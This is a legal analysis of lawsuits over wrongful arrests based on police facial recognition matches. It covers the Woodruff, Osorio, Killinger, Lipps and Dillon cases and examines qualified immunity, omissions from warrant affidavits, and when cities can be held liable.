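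Land listed three facts that Oliver had left out of the affidavit. The lineup photograph was eight years old, Woodruff was pregnant, and she had a tattoo on her right arm. Nothing indicated that Oliver had known about the pregnancy or the age of the photograph, which another detective had chosen. The tattoo was a closer question because Oliver had read Woodruff's criminal history, which recorded a tattoo on "UR ARM", apparently the upper right arm, and had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video.

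Levy thought that mentioning the tattoo mismatch might have been good practice and that leaving it out may have been negligent. But she did not consider the omission material, because the criminal history gave neither the tattoo's size nor its exact position. The tattoo might have faded, or been too small or too high on the arm for the camera to catch. Woodruff had also not shown that Oliver left the mismatch out deliberately or recklessly. The tattoo was in fact a large rose, but that could count against Oliver only if she had known it when she wrote the affidavit.

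This part of the ruling is open to dispute, because a judge at summary judgment is supposed to read the evidence in the plaintiff's favor, and a list of innocent explanations looks like something for a jury to weigh. Woodruff would probably have lost the point anyway. The victim said the woman wore a black jacket, which would have covered her upper arm, and an affidavit that mentioned the tattoo would still have contained his firm identification.

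Land's list did not include the driver's answer, so Levy did not have to decide whether the magistrate needed to hear it. The answer was arguably more useful to Porcha Woodruff's case than the tattoo, because it did not point to her. The driver, whom police had caught in the stolen car, knew the woman by a name close to the one she had given the victim, and he said she was one of his Facebook friends.

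Levy made no ruling on the software, which had drawn national attention to the case. The ACLU's lawyers had argued that the software search tainted the lineup by supplying a look-alike for it. Oliver and the city had already conceded that a match alone cannot supply probable cause, so if the lineup was worthless too, nothing was left to support it. The lawyers had expected the case to produce the country's first judicial opinion on these questions with a full record of evidence.

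In April 2025, however, Woodruff's side told Levy on the record that it was not adopting the argument. An outside group that files a brief usually cannot add a claim the parties have not made, so Levy declined to decide whether the software had tainted the victim's choice. She said this did not mean the ACLU's arguments were "not compelling", and she spent several pages on them. She added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had cited a decision that would have warned her against relying on the technology.

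Woodruff's claim of malicious prosecution depended on what Oliver did after realizing her own mistake. Oliver called a superior, who told her to establish Woodruff's alibi without questioning her for too long. She tried to reach the prosecutor, and at the arraignment she told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant, and set a personal bond of $100,000. Woodruff left custody at seven that evening and went to the hospital with contractions. Oliver told the prosecutor about the error the next morning.

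She also kept Woodruff's phone until that afternoon, saying this was to "clear her even more". A day later she applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records. She swore that she had probable cause to believe the records would help the case, but did not mention the pregnancy or the tattoo. A judge signed the warrant, though police never used it. On February 27 a different prosecutor told the court that he had no information about a mistaken identity.

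Levy concluded that no reasonable jury could find that Oliver had aided the prosecution after the arrest. She added that immunity would have protected Oliver even if Oliver had never told the prosecutor, because Land had cited no case that clearly forbids an officer to stay silent about a suspect's innocence. Other courts may not reason this way, but the ruling shows how little room the requirement of a closely similar precedent leaves for common sense.

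Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but said that Woodruff's arguments were not viable under current law. After the ruling, Land complained that investigators had relied too much on facial recognition, according to the Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. His side had declined to adopt a similar argument in April. He also said that Detroit had offered to settle before the decision and that he planned to appeal. No appellate ruling appears to have followed.

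### Osorio v. Kilmer

*Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter post based on the lawsuit and press coverage, gives the fullest public chronology of the events behind Osorio's suit. On August 30, 2024, a man presented a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, along with a Texas driver's license that police later suspected was also fake. The teller turned him away. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a facial recognition search on a still from the bank's camera. The search matched the man to an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to the Facebook profile of someone else.

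The suit does not explain why Kilmer settled on Osorio. It alleges that Osorio and the man at the bank differed in haircut, head shape and facial features, and had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. Kilmer allegedly did nothing more to confirm the match before he applied for a warrant. In the criminal complaint, he wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect but did not mention the software.

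Police arrested Osorio in Florida on January 9, 2025, and sent him to Kentucky. (ID Tech's summary of a Reuters report put the arrest in 2024.) He spent more than two weeks in jail before his release on bond, and a grand jury indicted him for felony forgery. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska.

Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal trial court for eastern Kentucky refused. According to ID Tech, he ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He wrote that the Fourth Amendment does not allow police to let a computer program decide whether there is probable cause, and he compared trusting an unverified match to shaking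 a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random.

The comparison understates the accuracy of the software, which is far better than chance on good photographs, but it is a fairer description of Kilmer's alleged use of it. When a search returns two different men, at least one match is wrong, and a detective who picks between them without further evidence is guessing.

The indictment could have been a serious obstacle, because in the Sixth Circuit an indictment normally establishes probable cause, which defeats a claim of malicious prosecution. The rule has an exception for an officer who set the case in motion with material falsehoods or omissions made knowingly or recklessly. Osorio's case therefore depends heavily on the words "investigatory tools".

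### What the magistrate did not know

The table applies the material omission test to a hidden software match. In this test, a judge adds the missing facts to the affidavit and reads it again. Osorio's column is based on his allegations. Woodruff's is hypothetical, because her lawyer did not make this argument.

| | Osorio | Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| What tied the suspect to the crime | "Investigatory tools" had identified him | The victim picked her photograph after spending hours with the offender |
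| What a judge would add | The tool was a facial recognition search of a bank camera still; it also matched another man; department policy treats a result as a lead only | The search used a poor image and returned 73 faces; nobody recorded how an investigator chose hers; the lineup was built around that choice |
| What is left | Nothing that points to Osorio rather than the other man | The victim's pick, which is weaker evidence than it first appeared |

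Meredith took the same view of Osorio's side, writing that there was "good reason" to think no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. In Woodruff's case, the answer would depend on how much a judge discounts an identification from that kind of lineup. Under *Ahlers*, the victim's pick would probably still be enough, unless the judge accepted that the way police found Woodruff was an apparent reason to doubt the victim.

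The plaintiff must also prove the officer's state of mind. Kilmer ran the search himself, so he knew what he was leaving out. Oliver received a name from one colleague and a lineup from another. Levy excused Oliver for the old photograph partly because Oliver had not chosen it. If one officer's knowledge does not count against another, dividing an investigation among several people makes it harder to prove that any of them misled the magistrate, even if nobody intended that.

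The Sixth Circuit took its general formula for reckless omissions from *Wilson v. Russo*, a 2000 decision by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighboring states. Under *Wilson*, an officer is reckless if he withholds a fact that any reasonable person would know the judge would want. A judge would surely want to know that an "identification" came from software whose results the department itself does not accept as identifications. By the same standard, a judge might have wanted to know about the tattoo.

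Warnings about the software have a legal effect that the people who write them may not have intended. A policy that calls a match a lead is evidence that the officer knew it was not an identification, although breaking a city's internal policy does not automatically violate the Constitution or make the officer liable for damages. The more clearly a department or vendor warns its users, the harder it is for an officer to defend relying on a match alone as an honest misunderstanding.

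A murder prosecution in Cleveland, Ohio, involved similar wording. Police wanted to search the home of Qeyeon Tolbert, a suspect in the killing of Blake Story. The detective's affidavit reported that police had "received an identification" of Tolbert from the "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence among agencies. The identification came from a facial recognition search that had produced photographs of several people, and someone had warned the detective that the result was only a lead, according to *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Clearview AI, whose product police used, also prints a disclaimer on its results, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief*.

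The trial judge, Richard McMonagle, threw out the evidence that police found in the house. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough by itself for probable cause, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed. In an April 2026 brief published by NACDL, lawyers defending the ruling argued that the detective had omitted material facts and had presented his own undisclosed inference as fact. The second argument fits Kilmer's complaint well, because the detective chose one of two men offered by the "investigatory tools", which had not themselves identified Osorio.

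Tolbert wanted to keep evidence out of a criminal trial, so he did not have to overcome qualified immunity, which protects officers only from damages. Criminal courts can therefore rule on matches hidden from a magistrate even if no earlier case has addressed the issue. Their rulings also apply to people who may be guilty, because the test depends on what the magistrate should have been told, regardless of what the search found.

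The same test defeats many plaintiffs, because a hidden fact helps them only if the case against them was weak without it. In the court district where Osorio is suing, a man named Wadkins sued a Lexington detective over a murder arrest that involved no software. He said the detective had concealed that the victim's sister suspected another man, a confidential informant, of being the gunman and of feeding police false tips. He said the detective had also left out that someone known as "Ghost" had recently come out of prison after a manslaughter conviction. The judge assumed that all of this was true and still found probable cause on the remaining evidence, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Lexington detective wins dismissal in suit over 2022 murder arrest*.

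Robert Dillon's suit in Florida may show what happens when police look beyond a facial recognition match. A search had scored him as a 93% match for a suspect in an attempted child abduction. In a proposed new complaint filed on November 30, 2026, Dillon alleges that police had run other searches and kept the results from the judge who signed the warrant. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, reports that these included contradictory facial recognition findings and license plate records with no sightings of his vehicles. The lack of plate sightings proves little, since cameras do not cover every road and an abductor might use someone else's car. The contradictory face searches matter more because they would have weakened the evidence police relied on.

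If Dillon can prove this, he will have what Woodruff lacked, which is evidence in police hands that pointed away from the suspect. The law also creates a bad incentive, because an officer who confirms an alibi must disclose it or risk a lawsuit, while one who never checks has nothing to disclose. Woodruff's lawyer lost on this point, and many of the errors in facial recognition arrests come from checks that nobody made.

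### Why one suit survived and the other failed

Part of the answer is the stage each case had reached. Levy had testimony, police records and an expert's report before her, while Meredith had a complaint whose allegations he had to accept. He decided that if events happened as Osorio describes them, Kilmer broke the law and has no immunity for now. Discovery might show that Kilmer compared the photographs carefully, telephoned someone or had another reason to suspect Osorio, in which case he would not have relied on "nothing more than" the software. Kilmer may raise immunity again at summary judgment.

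Still, an earlier ruling would not necessarily have saved Woodruff's case. Even read as generously as possible, her complaint described an arrest that followed a victim's identification. A judge could have allowed the case to proceed, since the Sixth Circuit discourages trial judges from granting immunity on the complaint alone. But the identification would have remained the main obstacle.

The eyewitness identification in Woodruff's case was probably the main difference between the two cases. According to Osorio, Kilmer did not confirm the match with anyone, even though a bank teller had dealt with the offender face to face. If Kilmer had put Osorio's booking photograph in a lineup and the teller had picked it, the affidavit could have reported an eyewitness identification, and Osorio would have faced the same difficulty as Woodruff. A lineup built around a software match adds little evidence,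 but it may greatly help an officer's legal defense.

Courts could close that gap by accepting the ACLU's argument about tainted lineups, and neither ruling prevents this. Levy expressly left the question open, and Meredith had no lineup to consider. Meredith's word "uncorroborated" leaves the same gap, since a later officer will say that a lineup, or even the officer's own comparison of two photographs, corroborated the match. Read narrowly, *Osorio* holds only that software alone is not enough, while a broader reading would require corroboration that does not depend on the suspect's face. Only the broader reading would have helped Woodruff, and she would have had to argue for it.

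Each side's arguments also mattered. Osorio attacked the software match directly. Woodruff attacked the photograph, the tattoo, the missing visit to her house and even the idea that the woman in the video had committed a crime. Levy rejected the last point because the affidavit described someone who seemed to have helped a carjacker, which Michigan law punishes like the crime itself. The footnote on immunity suggests that if Land had chosen better arguments, they might have produced a better precedent but still no money for Woodruff.

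### Does *Osorio* settle the law for later officers?

Immunity depends on the law at the time an officer acted. A ruling from November 2026 therefore cannot show that police had notice when they arrested Dillon in 2024 or Angela Lipps in 2025. Lawyers in those cases can quote Meredith's reasoning, but they will have to show that the point was already clear by then.

The ruling's weight for future arrests is uncertain. The Supreme Court requires either controlling law or a "robust consensus" of persuasive decisions that clearly prohibit the conduct. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the Court noted that one federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a later case. By that standard, a single ruling on a motion to dismiss does almost nothing to establish that the law clearly prohibits the conduct.

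The Sixth Circuit has used a more generous formula, which Levy quoted in her footnote on immunity. It lets judges look to the Supreme Court, the Sixth Circuit itself, and "courts within this circuit", and to decisions from elsewhere only in limited instances. Because Meredith's court is within the circuit, a person arrested in Ohio or Michigan in 2027 on a match alone could argue that *Osorio* gave fair warning. The officer would answer that Levy, in the same circuit, had thought an officer who relied on the technology would probably be immune. That answer is weakened by the fact that Levy's footnote dealt with a match plus an eyewitness and did not decide the question.

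An appeal could make the question much clearer. Officials who are denied immunity can usually appeal before trial, so Kilmer can go to the Sixth Circuit now. A published decision against him would bind every federal trial judge in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. If the appeals judges granted immunity without ruling on the arrest, the next detective could make the same argument. The ACLU's lawyers had warned Levy about this cycle, quoting an earlier Sixth Circuit opinion in which the judges feared that skipping new questions every time would give the government "carte blanche" to violate privacy rights.

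Osorio's side does not strictly need a precedent about software, because courts can refuse immunity when a violation is obvious, and Uniting Now's account suggests that Meredith thought this one was. The Sixth Circuit sometimes accepts such arguments. According to the Institute for Justice's *Hunting ice, unremarkable arson and lewdness at the founding*, it refused immunity to officers who made a compliant suspect urinate in his front yard when there were plenty of police on hand to take him to a toilet, though one judge dissented even in that case.

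The best reason to think that arresting someone on a bare software match is obviously unlawful in the same way is McMonagle's comparison with an anonymous tip. Police have known for decades that they cannot arrest a person merely because an unknown caller names him. On this view, a match is also an accusation from a source whose reliability the officer has not checked, even though a computer produced it. Department policies strengthen the argument, since it is hard for an officer to claim surprise at a rule his own employer had written down.

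The officer's lawyer would reply that the Supreme Court has repeatedly told judges not to define rights so generally. Almost any bad arrest violates the rule against arresting people without probable cause, so immunity would mean little if that rule were specific enough. Software also differs from an anonymous caller because government scientists have measured its error rates, and the best algorithms are better than people at matching strangers' faces. A detective in 2024 could have read that a product was more than 99% accurate and sincerely believed that its top candidate was the offender.

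That belief would have been wrong, since accuracy on good portraits does not carry over to a still from a bank camera. But qualified immunity protects reasonable mistakes, so it depends on whether a reasonable detective would have understood this. An officer in Florence should have, because the department there allegedly said in writing that a match does not establish identity. An officer whose department had no policy or training would have a better claim to immunity because the employer had prepared him so badly.

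*Facing State-Created Danger in Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a comment in the Washington Law Review, proposes a different claim. People harmed by police reliance on facial recognition would sue under the doctrine of state-created danger, which can make officials liable if their own actions expose a person to a danger she would not otherwise have faced. The doctrine fits the case of a Tennessee woman who was in no danger from a North Dakota bank fraud investigation until a facial recognition search produced her name.

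The state-created danger theory has two difficulties. Officers can claim qualified immunity against it too, and a new theory has even fewer precedents behind it. The theory also rests on the general right to due process, and in *Albright v. Oliver* (1994) four Supreme Court justices wrote that a person who complains of prosecution without probable cause should rely on the Fourth Amendment instead. A judge could therefore require the plaintiff to show a lack of probable cause after all.

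### Should a signed warrant protect the officer?

Before anyone arrested Woodruff, a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate had approved Oliver's request. In most lawsuits such approvals are a strong defense, for good reasons. Detectives are not lawyers, and the Constitution has a neutral magistrate decide whether there is probable cause so that police do not decide alone. It seems harsh to hold an officer liable for the magistrate's mistake. Officers who could be personally liable even after following the procedure might also seek fewer warrants and make more arrests on their own judgment, which would leave the public with less protection.

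The Supreme Court gave these reasons great weight in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), a case about an overly broad search warrant. The majority treated a magistrate's approval as the clearest sign that the officers had acted reasonably, and also credited them for showing the application to superiors and a prosecutor. An older decision, *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), protects the officials who hold a suspect. A Texas sheriff's office had jailed the wrong brother for several days on a valid warrant, and officers discovered the mistake when they compared him with a photograph of the wanted man. The justices found no constitutional violation, writing that "the Constitution does not guarantee that only the guilty will be arrested."

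The argument for holding the officer liable despite others' approval is that reviewers may know only what the officer tells them. A magistrate who reads "received an identification" cannot weigh a search that the officer did not mention. If three people approve a document based on one detective's account, they have not checked the facts independently. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to give officers complete protection, partly because a magistrate with a crowded docket may sign something he should have rejected. It held that an officer is liable if a reasonably well-trained officer in his position would have known that the affidavit did not establish probable cause.

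The two decisions can be reconciled. An officer may rely on a magistrate's judgment about facts the magistrate had, but not about facts the officer withheld. This rule seems right and explains why Kilmer's warrant has not protected him so far. It leaves a gap in cases like Porcha Woodruff's, where the officer sincerely believed what she wrote and the people who approved it had no reason to doubt her. An investigator picked one face from 73, two colleagues confirmed it, and a witness agreed, but none of them had to explain why they thought the woman was Woodruff.

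In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Vagle describes police use of AI as part of a wider pattern he calls cognitive surrender. He stresses that these systems have no agency and argues for ways to hold the people who use them accountable. Qualified immunity is poorly suited to that purpose because it excuses an officer who made the same mistake as everyone around her. A magistrate could do more by asking, before signing a warrant, how police first came to suspect the person named in it. In this case, Kilmer would have had to answer that a computer had suggested two men.

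## When is the city or police department liable?

A city cannot claim qualified immunity, so it can be liable for an arrest even if the officer could not have known at the time that it violated the Constitution. The injured person still has to prove that the city's written policy, settled custom or failure to train caused the violation.

An officer and a city can therefore get different results in the same case. In March 2026, Judge Miranda Du of the federal trial court in Nevada ruled that Reno police officer Richard Jager was immune for arresting Jason Killinger based on a casino's facial recognition match. She also let Killinger add the City of Reno as a defendant.

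### How a software error becomes the city's fault

A written policy would be the easiest basis for liability to prove. If a police manual told officers to arrest whomever the software named, the city would be responsible for the unlawful arrests that followed. But police policies on facial recognition usually say that a match is only a lead, so a city can argue that the officer disobeyed the policy. A city can also be responsible for a single decision by an official with final authority over the subject, as the Supreme Court held in *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986).

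A city can be liable for a custom, meaning a practice so common and persistent that it works like an official rule, even if its written policy says the opposite. The Washington Post found that 15 of the 23 departments with usable records had arrested people without independent evidence, mostly against their own policies. To prove a custom, the plaintiff has to show that officers regularly made such arrests and that the people who set policy knew, or should have known, and let it go on. Search records would be the natural proof, but few departments keep them.

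Claims that a city failed to train its employees are harder to win. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), which involved a woman who fell ill in police custody and got no medical help, the Supreme Court held that a city is liable only if its poor training shows "deliberate indifference" to people's rights. Carelessness is not enough. The plaintiff usually has to prove a pattern of similar violations by the city's own employees, which would have warned the city that its training was inadequate. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison after New Orleans prosecutors withheld a lab report that would have helped him. The Court overturned his $14 million verdict in *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) because he had not proved such a pattern.

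This requirement is hard for people misidentified by software to meet. The eighteen documented arrests involve more than a dozen agencies, most of them involved in only one arrest. Detroit police made three. According to the ACLU, Robert Williams's suit alleged that the city had no facial recognition policy when its officers arrested him, but that case settled.

Under *Canton*, a single violation can be enough, without a pattern, when the need for training is so obvious that the city should have seen it, as when a city gives its officers guns without teaching them when they may shoot. In *Connick*, the justices refused to extend this exception to prosecutors, who learn the relevant law in law school and have to keep up with it. Police officers have no comparable education in what a similarity score means, so a department that lets them act on scores looks more like the city in the gun example.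 A city would reply that every officer learns what probable cause is, and that a match is one more tip to weigh.

### Eleven hours in Reno

Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, took a break at the Peppermill casino on September 17, 2023. The casino's software matched him to a man it had barred months earlier for sleeping on the property, and security stopped him on his way out. The casino then called the police and reported that the software had positively identified the trespasser, according to Killinger's original *Complaint*, filed in July 2025.

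Jager, a rookie, heard on arrival that the match was "100%". Killinger had a Nevada driver's license that met the federal Real ID standard, and other documents in his name. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes the body camera recording, in which Jager acknowledged that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger running around". Jager then reasoned that a "reasonable and prudent person" would conclude from the software and the photographs that one man was carrying identification in two names.

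Jager called his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, who told him to make the arrest so that a fingerprint search could identify the man. Jager said he suspected that Killinger had help from someone at the state Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The city's early defense was that a Real ID can be fraudulent, as This Is Reno Radio reported. That is true, but a mistaken match was a much simpler explanation than a man barred for falling asleep obtaining a false license from a corrupt official to get back into a casino.

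Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, several of them in handcuffs, before his fingerprints cleared him, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1311* (2025).

The city continued to pursue the matter. *Thousands of unlawful arrests* (Robison, 2026), a Reno Gazette Journal story based on Killinger's revised complaint, gives the fullest account of what followed. The day after the arrest, Jager wrote in his report that Killinger had given casino security conflicting identification. Jager has since admitted that Killinger did not. The report also left out the three forms of identification in Killinger's pocket and his offer to get more from his vehicle.

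City prosecutors charged Killinger with trespass as "John Doe", even though the jail had established his name. A municipal judge found probable cause and ordered a trial. The city attorney, Jill Drake, eventually agreed to a dismissal that let the city refile the case, and said she would refer it to a fraud detective to see whether Killinger had committed identity theft. The detective concluded that he was innocent and that the casino had "screwed up". She later testified that her supervisor had ordered her not to write a report on her finding, according to a This Is Reno story that the AI Incident Database summarizes. Killinger alleges that months afterward a sergeant told Jager there was still probable cause to pursue Killinger for identity theft, but Jager declined.

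Killinger settled with the casino and at first sued only Jager. The case changed on January 22, 2026, when Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened and that a software match needed corroboration, which Killinger's case lacked. He apologized and acknowledged that he had received no training on facial recognition and arrests. He also said that the department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification, and that he had made such arrests before, perhaps hundreds of times.

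Killinger then asked to add a Fourth Amendment claim over the arrest and to name the city as a defendant. He filed the revised complaint on April 2, after Du's ruling. Jager's immunity covers only the arrest, and he still faces claims of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence.

### Why the city can owe money when the officer does not

Du's two rulings are consistent because of *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980). A Missouri city had fired its police chief without a hearing, about ten weeks before the Supreme Court first made clear that someone in his position was entitled to one. The justices held the city liable even though nobody at city hall could have known about that right. They reasoned that immunity protects individual officials from personal ruin over honest mistakes, a risk a city does not face. They also thought a city that might have to pay would take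 more care over its rules.

When an officer is immune, whether the city can still be liable depends on the reason for the immunity. If the judge finds that the arrest was lawful, the city generally isn't liable either, because its policy caused no violation. The Supreme Court said so in *City of Los Angeles v. Heller* (1986). If the judge finds that the arrest may have been unlawful but that no earlier case made this clear, the claim against the city can continue. Du presumably took the second view, since there would have been little reason to add Reno to the suit over a lawful arrest.

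The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Du, accepted this kind of split in *Horton v. City of Santa Maria* (2019). It granted police officers immunity over a prisoner's attempted suicide in a city jail but let the claim against the city continue.

A lack of training helps an officer argue that a mistake was reasonable, but it is also evidence against the department. The city can therefore be liable in some cases where immunity protects the officer.

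Adding Reno as a defendant also puts the city and Jager at odds. The city attorney's office represents Jager and argued that he had followed protocol by arresting Killinger to get a fingerprint check. The city also suggested in filings that officers considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked Peppermill for help in identifying suspects. These arguments help Jager look reasonable, but once Reno is a defendant, they are close to an admission that the arrest followed the city's normal practice.

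### What Killinger still has to prove

Killinger has unusually good evidence, though Reno has an answer to most of it.

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | What Reno can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Jager testified that officers accepted matches from reputable businesses | A custom | One rookie's impression does not establish what the whole department did |
| A sergeant told him to make the arrest | Supervisors shared the practice | A sergeant does not set policy, and his aim was to check an identity |
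| City filings called the software "so reliable" | The department knew of the practice and approved of it | Asking a casino for a lead is different from arresting on one |
| Jager had no training on facial recognition | Failure to train | Officers already learn what probable cause is |
| Jager said that after training he would decide differently | The missing training caused the arrest | He was speaking with hindsight, and his supervisor had approved the arrest |

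Jager's admission that he would decide differently may help prove causation. Causation is often hard to prove in a training claim because nobody can say for sure what a better-trained officer would have done, but here the officer has answered that question himself.

Killinger must first show that the arrest was unlawful, and Jager's apology does not settle that. The court decides whether there was probable cause, and Reno has a respectable argument that there was, because Jager compared the photographs himself and thought them "strikingly similar". The Supreme Court has also let police rely on a source that cannot explain its conclusions. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), it held that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can establish probable cause if the dog has proved reliable in controlled tests.

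The comparison to the dog cases helps Reno only if someone has tested the casino's system in conditions like the casino's. Nobody had publicly identified the system's maker when Biometric Update covered the revised complaint, and a guard's report of a "100%" match doesn't show how often the system is wrong. An officer also has to consider contrary evidence, so the dog cases would be a closer parallel if the driver had shown the officer an empty trunk.

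In *Hayes v. Florida* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not take a suspect to the station for fingerprinting without probable cause, a warrant or the suspect's consent. If Jager already had probable cause for trespass, the fingerprint check was harmless. If he did not, a protocol of arresting people to identify them would be the kind of policy that makes a city liable.

Killinger claims that Reno officers made "thousands" of unlawful arrests this way, but no court has tested that number. It would include arrests of people the software identified correctly, since those arrests are also unlawful if a match alone is not probable cause. People who were correctly identified have little reason to sue, which may explain how the practice could last for years without complaints. Reno can respond that jail fingerprinting would have exposed frequent errors, so the lack of other known cases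 suggests that the software was usually right. The booking records could show which side is correct, and Killinger's lawyers can now ask for them.

The city will also have trouble claiming that nobody warned it. In 2017 the US Department of Justice published a model policy for police under which search results are "advisory in nature" and do not establish probable cause. It also covers agencies that receive results from someone else, as happened in Reno. In neighboring Sparks, only five employees would have access to the city's proposed system, and messages about a result would carry a disclaimer that it is not a positive identification, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*.

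A city that ignores a federal template may be only careless, and *Canton* requires more than carelessness. But a city whose officers regularly relied on a casino's matches had more reason to read the template than one whose officers had never seen a match.

Reno police held a training session in September 2025, two months after Killinger sued, and told officers that facial recognition alone is not enough for an arrest, This Is Reno Radio reported. Killinger says that as of April 2026 the department still had no written policy and did not require the training. Federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove fault, so a jury may never hear about the session for that purpose. The restriction is meant to keep defendants from delaying fixes for fear of how a jury will see them.

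The ACLU and the Innocence Project began supporting Killinger in September 2026 (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit*). The next month, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) described the city's liability as depending on training. If so, Killinger is relying on the hardest available way to prove the city liable. He would arguably do better to rely on the custom Jager described. A city that accepts matches as identifications has made a choice, so Killinger would not need to show that it also failed to train its officers.

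Killinger is also asking for punitive damages. He cannot get them from Reno, because the Supreme Court ruled in *City of Newport v. Fact Concerts* (1981) that Section 1983 does not allow them against cities. Only Jager could owe them, and only on the claims that remain against him.

### Angela Lipps and the limits of a training claim

In September 2026, Angela Lipps sued Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, alleging that police treated a facial recognition result as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). US marshals had arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 (TechSpot, 2026, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*). Fargo police wanted her for bank fraud, and she spent about six months in jail.

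Her long detention is part of the reason the claim is so large, and it raises the question of whether Fargo should pay for time she spent in the custody of other authorities. A local judge in the state where police find a fugitive has little power to review the strength of the case. Under *Michigan v. Doran* (1978), once that state's governor has granted extradition based on a probable cause finding by a judge in the state seeking the fugitive, the local courts may not reconsider probable cause. The system therefore depends on the state seeking extradition to establish probable cause properly, which is a good reason to hold Fargo responsible for the later months if its police obtained the warrant unlawfully.

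Suing a city for failing to train its officers is harder in North Dakota than in Nevada. North Dakota's federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, decided in *Szabla v. City of Brooklyn Park* (2007) that a city cannot be deliberately indifferent to a right that courts have not yet clearly established. A police dog had bitten a man in a Minnesota park after officers gave no warning, and the law did not then clearly require one. The court said it was not giving the city immunity, but the effect on a plaintiff with a training claim is much the same. The Sixth Circuit took a similar position in *Arrington-Bey v. City of Bedford Heights* (2017), so the rule would also reach cities in Michigan and Kentucky.

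Lipps could answer that the right was clear, since police have never been allowed to arrest someone without probable cause. But a failure-to-train claim can also fail if the wrong is too obvious. In *Parrish v. Ball* (2010), the Eighth Circuit refused to hold an Arkansas county liable for failing to train a deputy not to commit sexual assault, because any officer should already know not to do that. If Lipps proves that the detective deliberately misled the judge who issued the warrant, Fargo can argue that officers don't need training to know that lying is wrong.

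A training claim therefore has to concern a rule that is clear in law but that an untrained officer may still misapply. Facial recognition fits fairly well, because the probable cause rule is old but an untrained officer may wrongly think a high score satisfies it. Inadequate training would also be the most natural explanation for the error if the detective honestly believed the result.

Lipps can avoid *Szabla* if she shows that Fargo had a policy or custom of arresting people on uncorroborated matches. *Owen* would then apply in full, and the city could not use the state of the law in 2025 as a defense. But she would need more than her own arrest to prove a custom, and she does not yet have testimony like Jager's.

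### Robert Dillon and the agency behind the search

Three public agencies were involved in the search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest in August 2024. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An investigator at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search on a system that the Pinellas County sheriff's office operates for agencies across Florida. Dillon, who is from Fort Myers, says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach.

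*Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) names all three agencies and two individuals, Scott O'Connell and James Walters. It names each sheriff, T.K. Waters of Jacksonville and Bob Gualtieri of Pinellas County, "in his official capacity". Legally, that is a suit against the office, so the same rules on policy, custom and training apply. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) drops only Gualtieri.

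A caption does not include the reason for such a change, and plaintiffs drop defendants for many reasons, such as reaching a private agreement or wanting to avoid a fight over dismissal. No judge appears to have ruled that a system operator cannot be liable. Waters, whose investigator ran the search, is still a defendant, so Dillon's suit now covers the agency that used the system but not the one that hosts it. There are legal reasons why a careful lawyer might sue only the agency that used it.

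Causation is one obstacle to holding the system's operator liable. The operator did not choose the image, pick Dillon from the results, prepare the lineup or ask for the warrant. Its lawyers would argue that others made those decisions and that the system worked as expected by returning faces that look alike. Training is another obstacle, because *Canton* concerns a city's duty to train its own employees, and the investigator who ran the search worked for Waters.

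Timing would also have been a problem for Dillon. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* points to a second wrongful arrest tied to the Pinellas system, apparently that of Beau Burgess in Orlando. But Burgess was arrested a year after Dillon, and under *Connick*, later incidents cannot show that an official had notice earlier. Burgess would be in a better position because he could argue that Dillon's arrest should have warned the operator, if he could show that the operator knew about it.

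The case for holding an operator liable depends on what it controls. It can decide who may log in, what training they need first, whether a search must return a face, what warning appears beside the result, and whether anyone audits how the results are used. Those are policies in the ordinary sense of the word, and they apply to every agency that uses the system. Access can be loose. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the search that named her came from an unknown member of an investigators' email list. If an operator knew that its users were arresting people based on a match alone and kept their accounts open, it would be hard to call its role passive. Proving that it knew would still be difficult, because the operator usually sees the search but not the arrest.

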